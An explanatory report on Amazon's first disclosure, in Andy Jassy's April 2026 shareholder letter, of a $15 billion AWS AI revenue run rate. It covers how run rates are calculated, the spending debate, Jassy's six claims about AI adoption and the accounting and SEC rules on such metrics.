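# Amazon's First AI Revenue Figure: The $15 Billion AWS Run Rate of April 2026

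## What did Amazon disclose in April 2026?

On April 9, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in a letter that AI services at Amazon Web Services (AWS) were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $15 billion a year. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, which rents computing power, data storage and software to other organizations over the internet. Amazon had never before given a dollar figure for AWS's AI revenue. In the same letter, Jassy defended a plan to spend about $200 billion in 2026, mainly on data centers and chips for AI.

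Amazon's cloud sales and spending have both grown since April. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported at the end of October that Amazon had raised its spending plan for the year to $220 billion in July, and that AWS's quarterly sales were 39% higher than a year before. The $15 billion therefore describes the first three months of 2026, not the business in December.

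### AWS and the yearly letter

Amazon is mostly a retailer by sales. It says in the letter that its 2025 sales were $717 billion, of which AWS contributed $129 billion, or 18%. The rest came from the North America and International segments, which include its stores, advertising and subscriptions.

AWS made $45.6 billion of Amazon's $80 billion operating profit in 2025, according to Halverson's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy defends spending $200 billion in AI push*. That is 57% of the profit on less than a fifth of the sales. AWS earned about 35 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue, compared with about 6 cents in the rest of the company. A change in AWS's growth therefore matters much more to shareholders than its share of sales would suggest.

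AWS first appealed to start-ups, such as Dropbox and Pinterest, that did not want to buy and run their own servers. Netflix decided in 2008 to move all its applications to AWS, and large companies and eventually the CIA followed. AWS also lets customers use AI without buying and running their own servers. They can rent machines with AI chips through EC2, the AWS service for computing capacity, or pay by use for finished models from several developers through Bedrock.

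Amazon founder Jeff Bezos wrote the company's first shareholder letter in 1997, the year it went public, and Amazon still attaches it to each new letter. The 2026 letter was Jassy's fifth since he succeeded Bezos in 2021, as GeekWire noted. The letters mix results with argument. In 1997 Bezos warned shareholders that, if forced to choose, Amazon would put future cash flows ahead of how its accounts looked. GeekWire saw a similar plea for patience in Jassy's letter, which made a broad case for the company's AI spending.

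Jassy's letter discloses the figure in part of one sentence: "AWS's AI revenue run rate is over $15 billion in Q1 2026". Jassy added that the rate was "ascending rapidly" and was nearly 260 times what AWS as a whole had reached at the same age. The word "over" makes $15 billion a minimum. The letter doesn't define AI revenue or give a figure for an earlier quarter.

Reuters reported in *Amazon cloud unit's annualized AI revenue exceeds $15 billion, CEO Jassy says* that this was the first time Amazon had released numbers on its cloud unit's AI business, which investors and analysts had waited years for. GeekWire also wrote that Amazon had not previously reported this type of figure, and described it as a preview of the quarterly results due a few weeks later.

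### How a run rate works

A revenue run rate scales a business's recent revenue up to a full year, by multiplying a quarter's revenue by four or a month's by twelve. A $15 billion run rate therefore equals $3.75 billion a quarter, or $1.25 billion a month. If Amazon used quarterly revenue, AWS recorded a little over $3.75 billion of AI revenue between January and March 2026. Amazon has not reported $15 billion of AWS AI revenue for any twelve-month period.

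A run rate shows what a year would bring if every quarter matched the last one, so it isn't a forecast either. For a growing business, it is higher than the past year's sales and lower than the next year's. At the end of 2025, for example, AWS as a whole had a run rate of $142 billion, about 10% more than its actual sales of $129 billion that year.

Amazon does not say whether it calculated the AI figure by multiplying a quarter's revenue by four or a month's by twelve. For a fast-growing business, using the last month of the quarter gives a higher figure, because that month's revenue is above the quarter's monthly average.

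Suppose, for illustration, that AI revenue grows 10% a month. If January brings in 100, February brings in 110 and March 121, for a quarterly total of 331. Multiplying that total by four gives an annual figure of 1,324, while multiplying March's revenue by twelve gives 1,452, which is 9.7% higher. The gap is close to one month's growth because the quarter's monthly average is roughly February's revenue, and March is one month later.

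With the same growth rate, the two methods imply different sales behind an identical headline of $15 billion:

| At 10% growth a month | If Amazon multiplied the quarter by four | If Amazon multiplied March by twelve |
|---|---|---|
| January | $1.13 billion | $1.03 billion |
| February | $1.25 billion | $1.14 billion |
| March | $1.37 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Revenue in the quarter | $3.75 billion | $3.42 billion |
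| Quarter times four | $15.0 billion | $13.7 billion |
| March times twelve | $16.5 billion | $15.0 billion |

Parts of AWS's AI business were growing much faster than 10% a month. According to the letter, Bedrock "nearly doubled month-over-month" in March. If a service's sales were flat in January and February and then doubled in March, its run rate based on March alone would be 50% higher than its run rate based on the full quarter. But Bedrock is only one part of AWS's AI revenue, and it is unclear from the letter whether its revenue or its usage nearly doubled, so this example does not show how far apart the two run rates are for AWS's AI business as a whole.

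Amazon's other run rates suggest that it calculated the AI figure by multiplying quarterly revenue by four, though Amazon has not confirmed this. It reported AWS sales of $35.6 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, and four times that is $142.4 billion, which matches the $142 billion in the letter. The same calculation fits the third quarter of 2026, when AWS sales were $46.0 billion and Jassy gave a run rate of $184 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Reuters also described the AI figure as based on first-quarter performance.

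### About a tenth of AWS

Reuters put the AI business at roughly 10% of AWS's $142 billion run rate. That is a fair approximation, since $15 billion divided by $142 billion is 10.6%, but the $15 billion is from the first quarter of 2026 and the $142 billion is from the fourth quarter of 2025. Amazon had not yet published its first-quarter results on April 9, so no newer total was available.

On April 29, Amazon (2026) reported first-quarter AWS sales of $37.6 billion, up 28% from a year earlier. Multiplied by four, that is an annual run rate of $150.4 billion, and Jassy gave the figure as $150 billion on that day's investor call (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The $15 billion AI run rate is 10.0% of this total. This share is the better of the two because the AI and AWS figures cover the same three months.

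AI's share of AWS's sales also depends on whether Amazon annualized the quarter or a single month. If Amazon had multiplied March's AI revenue by twelve, and that revenue was growing 10% a month, the quarter's AI revenue would have been $3.42 billion, or 9.1% of AWS's sales. The method makes little difference for AWS as a whole, because its sales rose only 5.6% from the previous quarter, or less than 2% a month. AI's share is about a tenth under any of these assumptions, but the disclosure isn't precise enough to support a decimal place.

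The run rates for AI and for all of AWS are easy to confuse because they differ by a single zero. In a summary of the April 29 results, Constellation Research's *AWS growth accelerates to 28% in Q1* mistakenly gives the AI run rate as over $150 billion, which is the total for all of AWS.

### The terms behind the spending

Investors wanted an AI revenue figure largely because they could already see the cost. Any comparison of AI revenue with cost involves four accounting terms.

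*Capital spending*, or capex, is cash a company spends on long-lived assets, which at AWS means land, power equipment, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear. *Depreciation* is the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, so $6 billion of servers with a six-year life would lower profit by $1 billion a year. *Free cash flow*, as Amazon calculates it, is cash from operations minus capital spending, so it falls by the full $6 billion when Amazon pays for the servers. *Backlog* is contracted revenue that Amazon has not yet recorded because it has not yet delivered the services.

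The difference between depreciation and free cash flow explains how Amazon's accounts could look both healthy and strained. Operating profit rose 17% in 2025, to $80 billion, while free cash flow fell from $38 billion to $11 billion. Free cash flow for the twelve months to the end of March 2026 was $1.2 billion, even though operations brought in 30% more cash than in the previous twelve months. D'Innocenzio reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion for the year to the end of September 2026.

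The $15 billion run rate is extrapolated from revenue AWS has already earned, whereas backlog is contracted work that AWS has yet to do, sometimes years ahead. Jassy cited customers' commitments, including one of more than $100 billion from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as evidence that the spending was not a gamble. Thurrott's *Amazon CEO Tries to Explain $200 Billion in AI Spending to Shareholders* objects that a commitment is only a promise, not revenue on the books. That is correct as accounting, but a signed contract is still better evidence of demand than a sales forecast. How much better depends on whether the customer will be able to pay.

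### How investors and the press took it

Amazon's shares were up 1.5% before the market opened on April 9 and closed 5.6% higher. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as Middle East peace talks lift sentiment* (2026) reports the closing gain and links it to the AI revenue figure. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.62% that day, so the broader market's rise accounts for only a small part of Amazon's gain.

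It is harder to tell how much of the rest the $15 billion figure explains. The same letter disclosed that Amazon's chips business had passed a run rate of $20 billion, double the figure from two months earlier, and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity Amazon was paying for in 2026. Either disclosure could have moved the shares on its own. Retail stocks also rose 4.1% as a group, though Amazon's own gain may have accounted for part of that. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) is more careful about the cause, citing the new data on AWS's AI business as one potential reason.

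In February, by contrast, Amazon's shares fell as much as 10% in after-hours trading when it first announced the $200 billion plan alongside its fourth-quarter results, according to Quartz (2026). The plan was no smaller by April, but investors now had a revenue figure to compare it with and more detail about chips and customers.

Most of the press treated the letter as a defense of the spending, with the revenue figure as supporting evidence. Halverson, in the Seattle Times, led with the $200 billion and Jassy's denial that AI was a bubble. GeekWire called the letter a "data-heavy defense" of Amazon's biggest bets and took Jassy's remark that the company was not investing "on a hunch" as its thesis. Semafor covered the letter alongside Meta's $21 billion deal for computing capacity, struck the same day, and worries that conflict in the Middle East would raise energy costs. Reuters, unusually,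 led with the $15 billion.

The letter barely mentions the independent merchants who account for most of the products sold on Amazon's website, according to *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's annual letter to shareholders didn't say* (2026), from the trade publication Modern Retail. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an analyst who follows that marketplace, called the omission "striking".

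## What six claims does Jassy's letter make about AI?

Jassy presented his case for AI as a reply to a public debate about whether the technology is over-hyped, whether it has produced a bubble, and whether the profits will justify the spending. His answers, "at least for Amazon", were "no, no, and yes". The "yes" covers profit margins and return on invested capital, which is a year's operating profit after tax divided by the money invested in the business.

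Jassy then gave six "truths that are hard to debate", which Amazon also published as a separate article. In plain words, they are:

1. People and companies have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology.
2. Companies are choosing AWS for their AI work.
3. AWS would be growing even faster if it had more capacity.
4. Amazon's chips business is already large, improves AWS's economics and will become bigger than most people think.
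5. Fast growth depresses AWS's cash flow at first, because Amazon pays for data centers and chips well before it can bill customers for using them.
6. Customers have already committed to a substantial portion of the new capacity, which makes the spending predictable.

Some of these claims are much more debatable than Jassy suggests. The future size of the chips business is a forecast, and only Amazon knows how much business it turns away. The words "at least for Amazon" also make his position narrower than it first sounds. Amazon could earn a good return on its data centers while investors in other AI companies lost money.

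The six claims support a broader rule about investing. Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's 2025 shareholder letter* (2026) summarized the rule as investing heavily at turning points and accepting weaker short-term results for a long-term gain. The rule only helps if AI is a turning point, and Jassy relies heavily on the speed of its adoption to show that it is.

### Is AI the fastest-adopted technology?

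Jassy's main example is ChatGPT. He writes that it reached 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022, four times faster than TikTok and 15 times faster than Instagram. These numbers match those in Hu's February 2023 Reuters article, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Analysts at the bank UBS had estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January. Data from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, showed that TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million, 4.5 times as long as ChatGPT, and Instagram took two and a half years, 15 times as long.

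But the 100 million figure was an estimate. UBS drew on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic, which showed about 13 million different visitors a day. Converting daily visitors to monthly users requires an assumption about how often the same people come back. Similarweb had not confirmed the figures when Reuters published. Carr repeated them on Similarweb's own site that week, in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, above a notice that the firm's data include estimates and extrapolations. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from the research group Epoch AI, also qualifies the record, calling ChatGPT only "purportedly" the fastest-growing consumer app in history.

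ChatGPT also lost that record in 2023. Threads, a social network from Meta, passed 100 million sign-ups in five days that July, according to CBS News' *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says Threads has passed 100 million signups* (2023). Sign-ups are a looser measure than monthly users, and Threads could draw users from Instagram, which Meta also owns. Still, Threads' growth shows that reaching 100 million quickly is weak evidence of a technology's importance. Jassy's more recent figure of over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users is better evidence because it shows that people kept using the product.

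Surveys are an even better test because they cover AI in general and measure use rather than registration. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reported that 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

Whether that is a record depends on the starting date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, start instead from GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Measured from then, AI's spread at work has been "fast but not without precedent", and about level with the internet's.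 The table uses their survey figures and adds a row that starts from ChatGPT.

| Technology | Start of the clock | US workers using it for their jobs | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | First mass-market machines, 1977 | 25% in 1984 | 7 |
| Personal computer | First mass-market machines, 1977 | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 26% in 2000 | 5 |
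| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, February 2019 | 45% in mid-2026 | 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45% in mid-2026 | 3.5 |

ChatGPT seems a fairer starting point than GPT-2. Ordinary people could buy a computer in 1977 or an internet connection in 1995, whereas GPT-2 mostly interested researchers. If we count from ChatGPT, Jassy is right about American workers, at least when AI is compared with computers and the internet.

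The *International AI Safety Report* puts AI adoption above 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but below 10% in many lower-income countries. American companies trail their employees in adopting AI. Esposito and Zhang cite a Census Bureau survey in which 24% of businesses with employees were using AI in October 2026.

### Is AI moving ten times faster than electricity?

Jassy also compares AI with electricity. He writes that when Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in 1882, most people saw a better way to light a room and could not foresee that electricity would reorganize every factory. He says electricity "took 40 years to get where it was going" and AI "appears to be moving ten times faster".

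Forty years is about right for American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of an electric motor in manufacturing to around 1883. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that motors still provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machines by 1900. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the share passed 50% around 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929. Jassy's 40 years end in 1922, between those two dates.

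The reasons for the delay matter more for the comparison than its length. The economic historian Paul David made the dynamo (the machine that generates electric current) a standard example of how slowly a major invention can raise productivity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove its machines through belts and overhead shafts. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

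The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But this usually required a new factory, and David and Wright argue that owners were slow to switch mainly because replacing a plant that still worked didn't pay. Cheaper power from regional utilities after 1914 and the investment boom of the 1920s helped owners make the change. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labor and capital together, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Besides electricity, David and Wright credit the steep rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, which also led employers to reorganize work.

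"Ten times faster" can therefore mean two different things. If Jassy is comparing how many people used each technology at the same age, ten times is an understatement. Devine counts 250 of the first practical factory-scale motors running in American cities in late 1886, four years after Edison's station opened. By Devine's figures, motors still made up only about a quarter of one percent of factories' power capacity in 1889. Nearly half of American workers were using generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

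If he means that AI will get there in a tenth of the time, the 40 years become four, which ended in November 2026. AI had spread widely by then but had not yet reorganized most work. The St. Louis Fed's economists call adoption "widespread but shallow." Fewer than 3% of job tasks were ones where more than half of the people doing the task used AI for it. Workers in the same survey project said that AI assisted 6.3% of their work hours and saved them 2.2%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. These are workers' own estimates and could miss work that AI agents do on their own. Even so, they are far below the half of factory power that electricity supplied in 1919.

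AI does have one clear advantage over electricity, since most of its users already own what they need. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models and is a large AWS customer, attributes AI's fast adoption partly to its running on existing digital infrastructure and needing no special training. This is true for users, but the companies that serve them need new data centers, chips and power lines, which take years to build.

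### Does fast adoption rule out a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for assets than the income from them will ever justify. A technology can still spread quickly and change the economy during a bubble. In Esposito and Zhang's figures, the share of American workers using the internet on the job rose from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001, while the stock prices of internet companies were collapsing. Many people who invested in the internet lost money, even though its enthusiasts were largely right about the technology.

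Sceptics also argue that AI should be judged by how deeply it is integrated into the economy rather than by user numbers, a view described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Regulation, legal liability and the effort of reorganizing companies could slow that integration however capable AI becomes. The delay would matter to investors because Amazon expects its chips and servers to last only five or six years. If customers take 15 years to redesign their work around AI, much of the equipment Amazon bought in 2026 will be out of service before the largest gains arrive.

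Supporters reply that such a lag is normal even for technologies that later transform the economy, and that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did. They also argue that highly capable AI, unlike electric motors, might speed up its own integration. The surveys give this view some support. AI-assisted work rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of hours in less than two years. The St. Louis Fed's economists also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, so adoption could deepen without many new users.

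Revenue is better evidence of adoption than either kind of survey. Jassy notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a revenue run rate "reportedly approaching $30 billion", so customers were paying for AI on a scale that free sign-ups can't show. But the two companies' combined $60 billion was less than a third of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon's spending buys assets that last for years and some of it has nothing to do with AI, but it does show how much growth the spending assumes. Fast adoption is good evidence against the view that AI is over-hyped, but much weaker evidence against the view that companies are overpaying to supply it.

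### Why does Jassy think customers choose AWS?

Jassy supports his claim that AWS is popular by citing the $15 billion run rate, which he compares with AWS's own sales three years after its launch. The figure shows a large and growing business, but not that customers prefer AWS to its rivals. Investors had doubted that preference in July 2025. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing* (Del Rey, 2025) describes Amazon's shares falling after better-than-expected results, as Jassy defended AWS's position in AI to analysts.

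Jassy gives four reasons for choosing AWS. One is that AWS offers more kinds of AI service than its competitors: SageMaker for building models, Bedrock for using finished ones, cheaper computing on Amazon's Trainium chips, tools for building AI agents, and ready-made agents such as Kiro, which writes software. Anyone can check that these products exist, but whether the range is "broader" than a rival's depends on what one counts. A broader range also matters little to a customer who needs only two services.

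Jassy also argues that customers want to run AI close to their other applications and data, and that far more of these are in AWS than anywhere else. The aim is to reduce latency, the time information takes to travel between computers. Latency hardly matters for one question to a chatbot, because the answer itself takes seconds to produce, but it matters more for an agent that consults a company's databases hundreds of times to finish a job. The letter includes no figures on where customers keep their data. Jassy has said that about 85% of the world's IT spending is still on companies' own premises, so much of the data that AI might use is probably not in any cloud yet.

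His next reason is that customers who use more AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary services, such as storage and general computing. Amazon can see this in its billing records, but outsiders have to infer it from AWS's total sales. The link is plausible, since *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that training methods and AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors as well as AI chips. But it better explains why AI customers are valuable to AWS than why they chose AWS.

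Finally, Jassy writes that AWS has the strongest security and reliability of any provider. This should be the easiest reason to test, because outages and security breaches at large cloud companies tend to become public. But he offers no comparison and says only that customers "continue to remark" on AWS's performance.

Later figures show that customers are at least choosing Bedrock in large numbers. It had hundreds of thousands of customers by July, and had added more in six months than in its first two years. In October, Jassy said that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock had grown nearly sevenfold in a year, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). But many companies use several clouds, so choosing AWS for one project doesn't mean rejecting its competitors.

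### Could AWS be growing even faster?

Cloud companies often measure capacity in gigawatts because electricity supply limits how many chips a data center can run. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jassy writes that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, expects to double its total by the end of 2027, and earns money from new capacity as fast as it can install it. AWS still had "capacity constraints that yield unserved demand", meaning that customers wanted to buy computing it could not supply.

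Doubling AWS's capacity in the two years from the end of 2025, as planned, would mean growth of about 41% a year. The letter doesn't give AWS's total capacity, so the increase can't be converted into gigawatts. If revenue per gigawatt stayed the same, sales could also grow by about 41% a year, and they were already growing at 39% in the third quarter of 2026. For sales to grow much faster, AWS would have to add capacity more quickly or earn more from each gigawatt.

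Jassy also mentioned in an aside that two large customers had each asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026. Amazon refused because other customers needed it. Graviton is a general-purpose processor rather than an AI chip, so the requests were not direct evidence of demand for AI, although AI agents also use ordinary processors. Jassy did not name the customers or mention a price. A customer also risks little by asking for everything during a shortage, and one that expects to get only part of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

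The shortage continued after April. On July 30, Jassy told analysts that even the higher budget of $220 billion would leave Amazon without "enough capacity to meet all the demand" in 2026. He expected the same in 2027 and called the demand already lined up for 2028 "striking". Millward attributes the extra $20 billion to higher prices for memory and other components, so it would not do much to close the gap.

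In October, Jassy said customers were taking up capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. AWS was adding an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day. According to Millward, he also said Amazon could see large deals coming into 2029 and would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

AWS's sales fit the claim that supply was limiting its growth. Growth rose from 24% at the end of 2025 to 28%, 37% and then 39% in the first three quarters of 2026, as new data centers opened. If AWS had lacked customers, the extra capacity would have stood idle. Revenue alone doesn't show whether AWS sold more or charged more, but such a large acceleration makes overbuilding in 2026 hard to believe.

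Unserved demand is less reliable evidence about later years. Some of the waiting customers would leave if AWS charged more. Amazon has not published the size of the shortage, and a company that asks three cloud providers for the same capacity can be counted in all three providers' estimates of demand. Some buyers are AI developers that pay for computing partly with investors' money, so their demand depends on whether they can keep raising it. Shortages also encourage every provider to build at once. The data centers that Amazon started in 2026 will need customers for 30 years or more, and a waiting list in 2026 is evidence about only the first few of those years.

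### What did critics find missing?

Most complaints about omissions concerned Amazon's other businesses. Modern Retail checked the letters back to 2016 and found that this was the first without the word "seller", even though independent sellers had been complaining about new fees and slower payments. Advertising, which brought in $68.6 billion in 2025, got one sentence, while "AWS" appeared 46 times, according to PPC Land (2026). Advertising sales were more than four times the AI run rate and were growing by 23% a year at the end of 2025.

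People in the advertising industry disagreed about the reason. PPC Land quotes one who thought Jassy was catering to shareholders who find advertising dull, and another who suggested the business was doing too well to need explaining. A former Amazon employee said Jassy cared more about AI and AWS.

Jassy wrote that AI would reinvent every customer experience, but he did not mention Rufus, the shopping assistant that Amazon had often cited as an example. He also did not mention brands' complaints that AI shopping features had listed their products without permission. Juozas Kaziukėnas, a marketplace analyst, told Modern Retail that Rufus was promising but "not yet so important" as a business.

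## Why had Amazon given no AI figure before, and what rules apply to one?

For almost three years before the April 2026 letter, Amazon described its AI revenue without giving a figure, even though analysts kept asking for something more exact. No accounting rule required Amazon to provide one, and the guidance that covers a figure like the $15 billion run rate is fairly loose.

### How did Amazon describe its AI revenue from 2023?

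In August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's launch, Jassy told analysts that every Amazon business had several projects under way in generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code (Jones, 2023, *Andy Jassy summed up Amazon’s A.I. game plan*). His statement covered the company's AI work but not sales from it.

In October, on the call recorded in Amazon's *Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked when generative AI would bring in "tangible" sales. Jassy replied that it was already "a pretty significant business" by almost any measure, and that he expected it to bring AWS tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. Earlier in the call, he had said that other companies' public AI numbers were hard to compare "apples-to-apples". He added that Amazon's own AI business compared very favorably with them, but he gave no number to support this.

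Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs tried again in February 2024, in a call transcribed in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. He asked how much AI and the conversion of backlog into sales had each contributed to AWS's faster growth. Amazon's head of investor relations said the backlog was $155.7 billion. On AI, Jassy said only that revenue was "a pretty big number" in absolute terms but "still relatively small" beside AWS's $100 billion run rate. The answers differed in precision because accounting rules require companies to disclose contracted revenue they have yet to earn, but no rule is specific to AI.

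In April 2024, Jassy told analysts that AWS had "accumulated a multi-billion-dollar revenue run rate already" from AI, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon CEO*. Amazon used that phrase for the next two years. Jassy repeated "multi-billion dollar" in August, according to a call transcript hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. In October he added that the AI business was growing at a triple-digit percentage, more than three times as fast as AWS had grown at the same stage, Computing's *AWS sales up 19% to $27.5bn* reported. He used almost the same words in his April 2025 shareholder letter.

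Triple-digit growth means revenue at least doubles in a year. If "multi-billion" meant at least $2 billion in April 2024, the rate should have been at least about $4 billion by April 2025, yet Amazon still called it "multi-billion," a term that would also have fitted $9 billion.

Jassy also changed the label, from "GenAI revenue" in February 2024 to "our AI business" by August. The second label could include older machine-learning services. Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, complained about this kind of vagueness in his notes on the 2025 letter, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (Jassy and Quinn, 2025). He wrote "Be specific, please" after seeing an Amazon job advertisement that called S3, AWS's basic storage service, an "AI service".

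### What did analysts ask for in 2025?

By July 2025 the questions had become blunter. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley told Jassy that Wall Street thought AWS was "falling behind in gen AI". Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses were growing nearly twice as fast at the time. Nowak also asked why AWS's growth shouldn't pick up in the second half of the year. Jassy was optimistic but did not answer that directly, according to Del Rey.

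Growth did pick up, to 20.2% in the third quarter. In October, Colin Sebastian of the investment bank Baird asked how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from ordinary cloud services. Jassy mentioned inference, training, Bedrock, agents and companies moving their systems to the cloud, but did not split the growth between AI and the rest (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

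On the same call, Jassy gave figures for smaller parts of the business. Amazon Connect, a service for call centers, had passed a $1 billion run rate. The shopping assistant Rufus was on track to add more than $10 billion a year to Amazon's sales. Revenue from the Trainium2 chip had grown 150% in one quarter. Amazon therefore had no general objection to publishing run rates or AI-related figures it had calculated itself.

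Amazon may have withheld the total to protect customer confidentiality. Jassy said in October 2025 that a small number of very large customers were using Trainium. If a few customers also made up much of AWS's AI revenue, a total would have given competitors a rough idea of what those customers were paying. This is an inference, as Jassy did not give this reason on the call. A simpler possibility is that the total was not yet impressive.

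### Did Amazon do the same with AWS?

Amazon was even slower to publish figures for AWS itself. AWS began selling storage and computing in 2006, but Amazon did not report it as a separate business until April 2015. Before then, investors had to estimate AWS's sales from a line called "other", which also included smaller businesses. In the 2026 letter, Jassy compares AI revenue with AWS's $58 million run rate three years after its commercial launch, when Amazon did not yet disclose AWS's sales.

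AWS had sales of $4.6 billion in 2014, the last full year before Amazon began reporting it separately. That was about 5% of Amazon's $89 billion in total sales. The AI run rate of April 2026 was more than three times AWS's 2014 sales, but about 2% of Amazon's 2025 sales.

The 2015 disclosure also gave investors much more information. Amazon began to publish AWS's sales and operating profit every quarter, so investors could see that the business made money. In April 2026 Amazon gave a single revenue figure for AWS's AI business and no profit figure, so at $15 billion a year the business could be very profitable or barely profitable.

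### Do accounting rules require an AI figure?

The American accounting standard ASC 280 requires companies to report results by *operating segment*. An operating segment is a part of a company that earns revenue and has its own financial results, which the top decision-maker regularly reviews when deciding where to put money and people. A company must generally report separately any segment that makes up at least 10% of total revenue, profit or assets.

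AWS is one of Amazon's three segments. The standard defines segments by how managers run a company, so strong investor interest in AI does not make it a segment. AWS sells AI alongside storage, databases and ordinary computing, often to the same customers, so Amazon can reasonably treat all of it as one business.

The 10% tests apply only to parts of a company that already qualify as operating segments. Even if AI had qualified, it would have fallen far short of the revenue test in April 2026. It might have passed the asset test, given how much Amazon has spent on AI chips and data centers.

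ASC 280 also requires companies to report sales for each product or service, or for each group of similar ones. Amazon reports advertising on its own line, although advertising is not a segment, and everything AWS sells on another. It could add a line for AI in the same way without changing its segments. Whether AI computing is "similar" to other computing is a matter of judgment, and Amazon has so far reported them together.

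Another accounting standard, ASC 606, requires companies to break down their revenue in a way that shows what affects it. They must consider what they tell investors elsewhere, including in earnings releases and presentations, when choosing the categories. The more regularly Amazon publishes an AI figure, the harder it is to argue that the split is too unimportant to include in the accounts, though publishing the figure doesn't by itself make an AI line mandatory.

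For now, the run rate is not part of the financial statements that Amazon's auditors examine each year. Those statements include AWS's total sales, so an outsider can rely on the total much more than on the AI share. The AI figure may still be right, but no independent accountant has vouched for how Amazon separated AI sales from the rest.

### What does the SEC expect of a company's own metrics?

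Companies publish many numbers that accounting standards don't define, such as monthly users or sales per store. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, issued guidance on these "key performance indicators" on January 30, 2020. The guidance interprets existing disclosure requirements without changing them, according to Moss Adams' *SEC Issues Guidance on Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020). Proskauer's *SEC Issues Guidance on the Use of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) describes the expectations in the guidance as consistent with comments the SEC's staff had already made.

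Mayer Brown's *SEC Issues MD&A Guidance* (2020) explains that the guidance covers the section of a company's SEC filings in which managers discuss its results. Jassy's letter is a different kind of document, so omitting an item on the SEC's list did not breach the guidance. The general ban on misleading investors applies to the letter, as it does to the company's other public statements. The list is still useful for judging Amazon's figure, because it sets out what the regulator thinks investors need in order to understand a number that a company has devised itself.

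The table compares the letter with the main points of the SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*. The SEC "generally" expects the first four disclosures and tells companies to consider whether they need to make the last two.

| SEC guidance | Jassy's letter on AI revenue |
|---|---|
| A clear definition of the metric | None beyond the words "AWS's AI revenue" |
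| How the company calculates it | Names the quarter, but not whether Amazon multiplied a quarter by four or a month by twelve |
| Why it is useful to investors | No direct explanation, though Jassy uses it as evidence that companies choose AWS for AI |
| How managers use it to run the business | Nothing |
| Estimates or assumptions behind it | Nothing |
| Changes in method, with their reasons and effects | Nothing, and no earlier dollar figure to compare |

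Amazon explained its chips revenue more carefully in the same letter. Jassy listed the three chip families behind the $20 billion run rate, said that Amazon earned this revenue only through EC2, and gave a second figure calculated on a different basis. A similar sentence or two about AI revenue would have filled the most important gaps.

The last row of the table became more important once Amazon updated the figure. Axios' *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off* (2026) put the AI run rate at $25 billion in July. Anyone who compares that with April's $15 billion must assume that Amazon counted the same services the same way both times. If Amazon had widened its definition in between, some of the apparent growth would come from that change. Nothing in particular suggests it did, but outsiders can't rule it out without a published definition.

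Companies are also supposed to have internal checks on such numbers. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) advises them to involve the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee financial reporting, and to first check whether other rules already cover the metric. For example, the SEC requires companies to reconcile measures such as free cash flow with standard accounting figures, and Amazon publishes that reconciliation with its results.

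### Why did Amazon publish the figure in April 2026?

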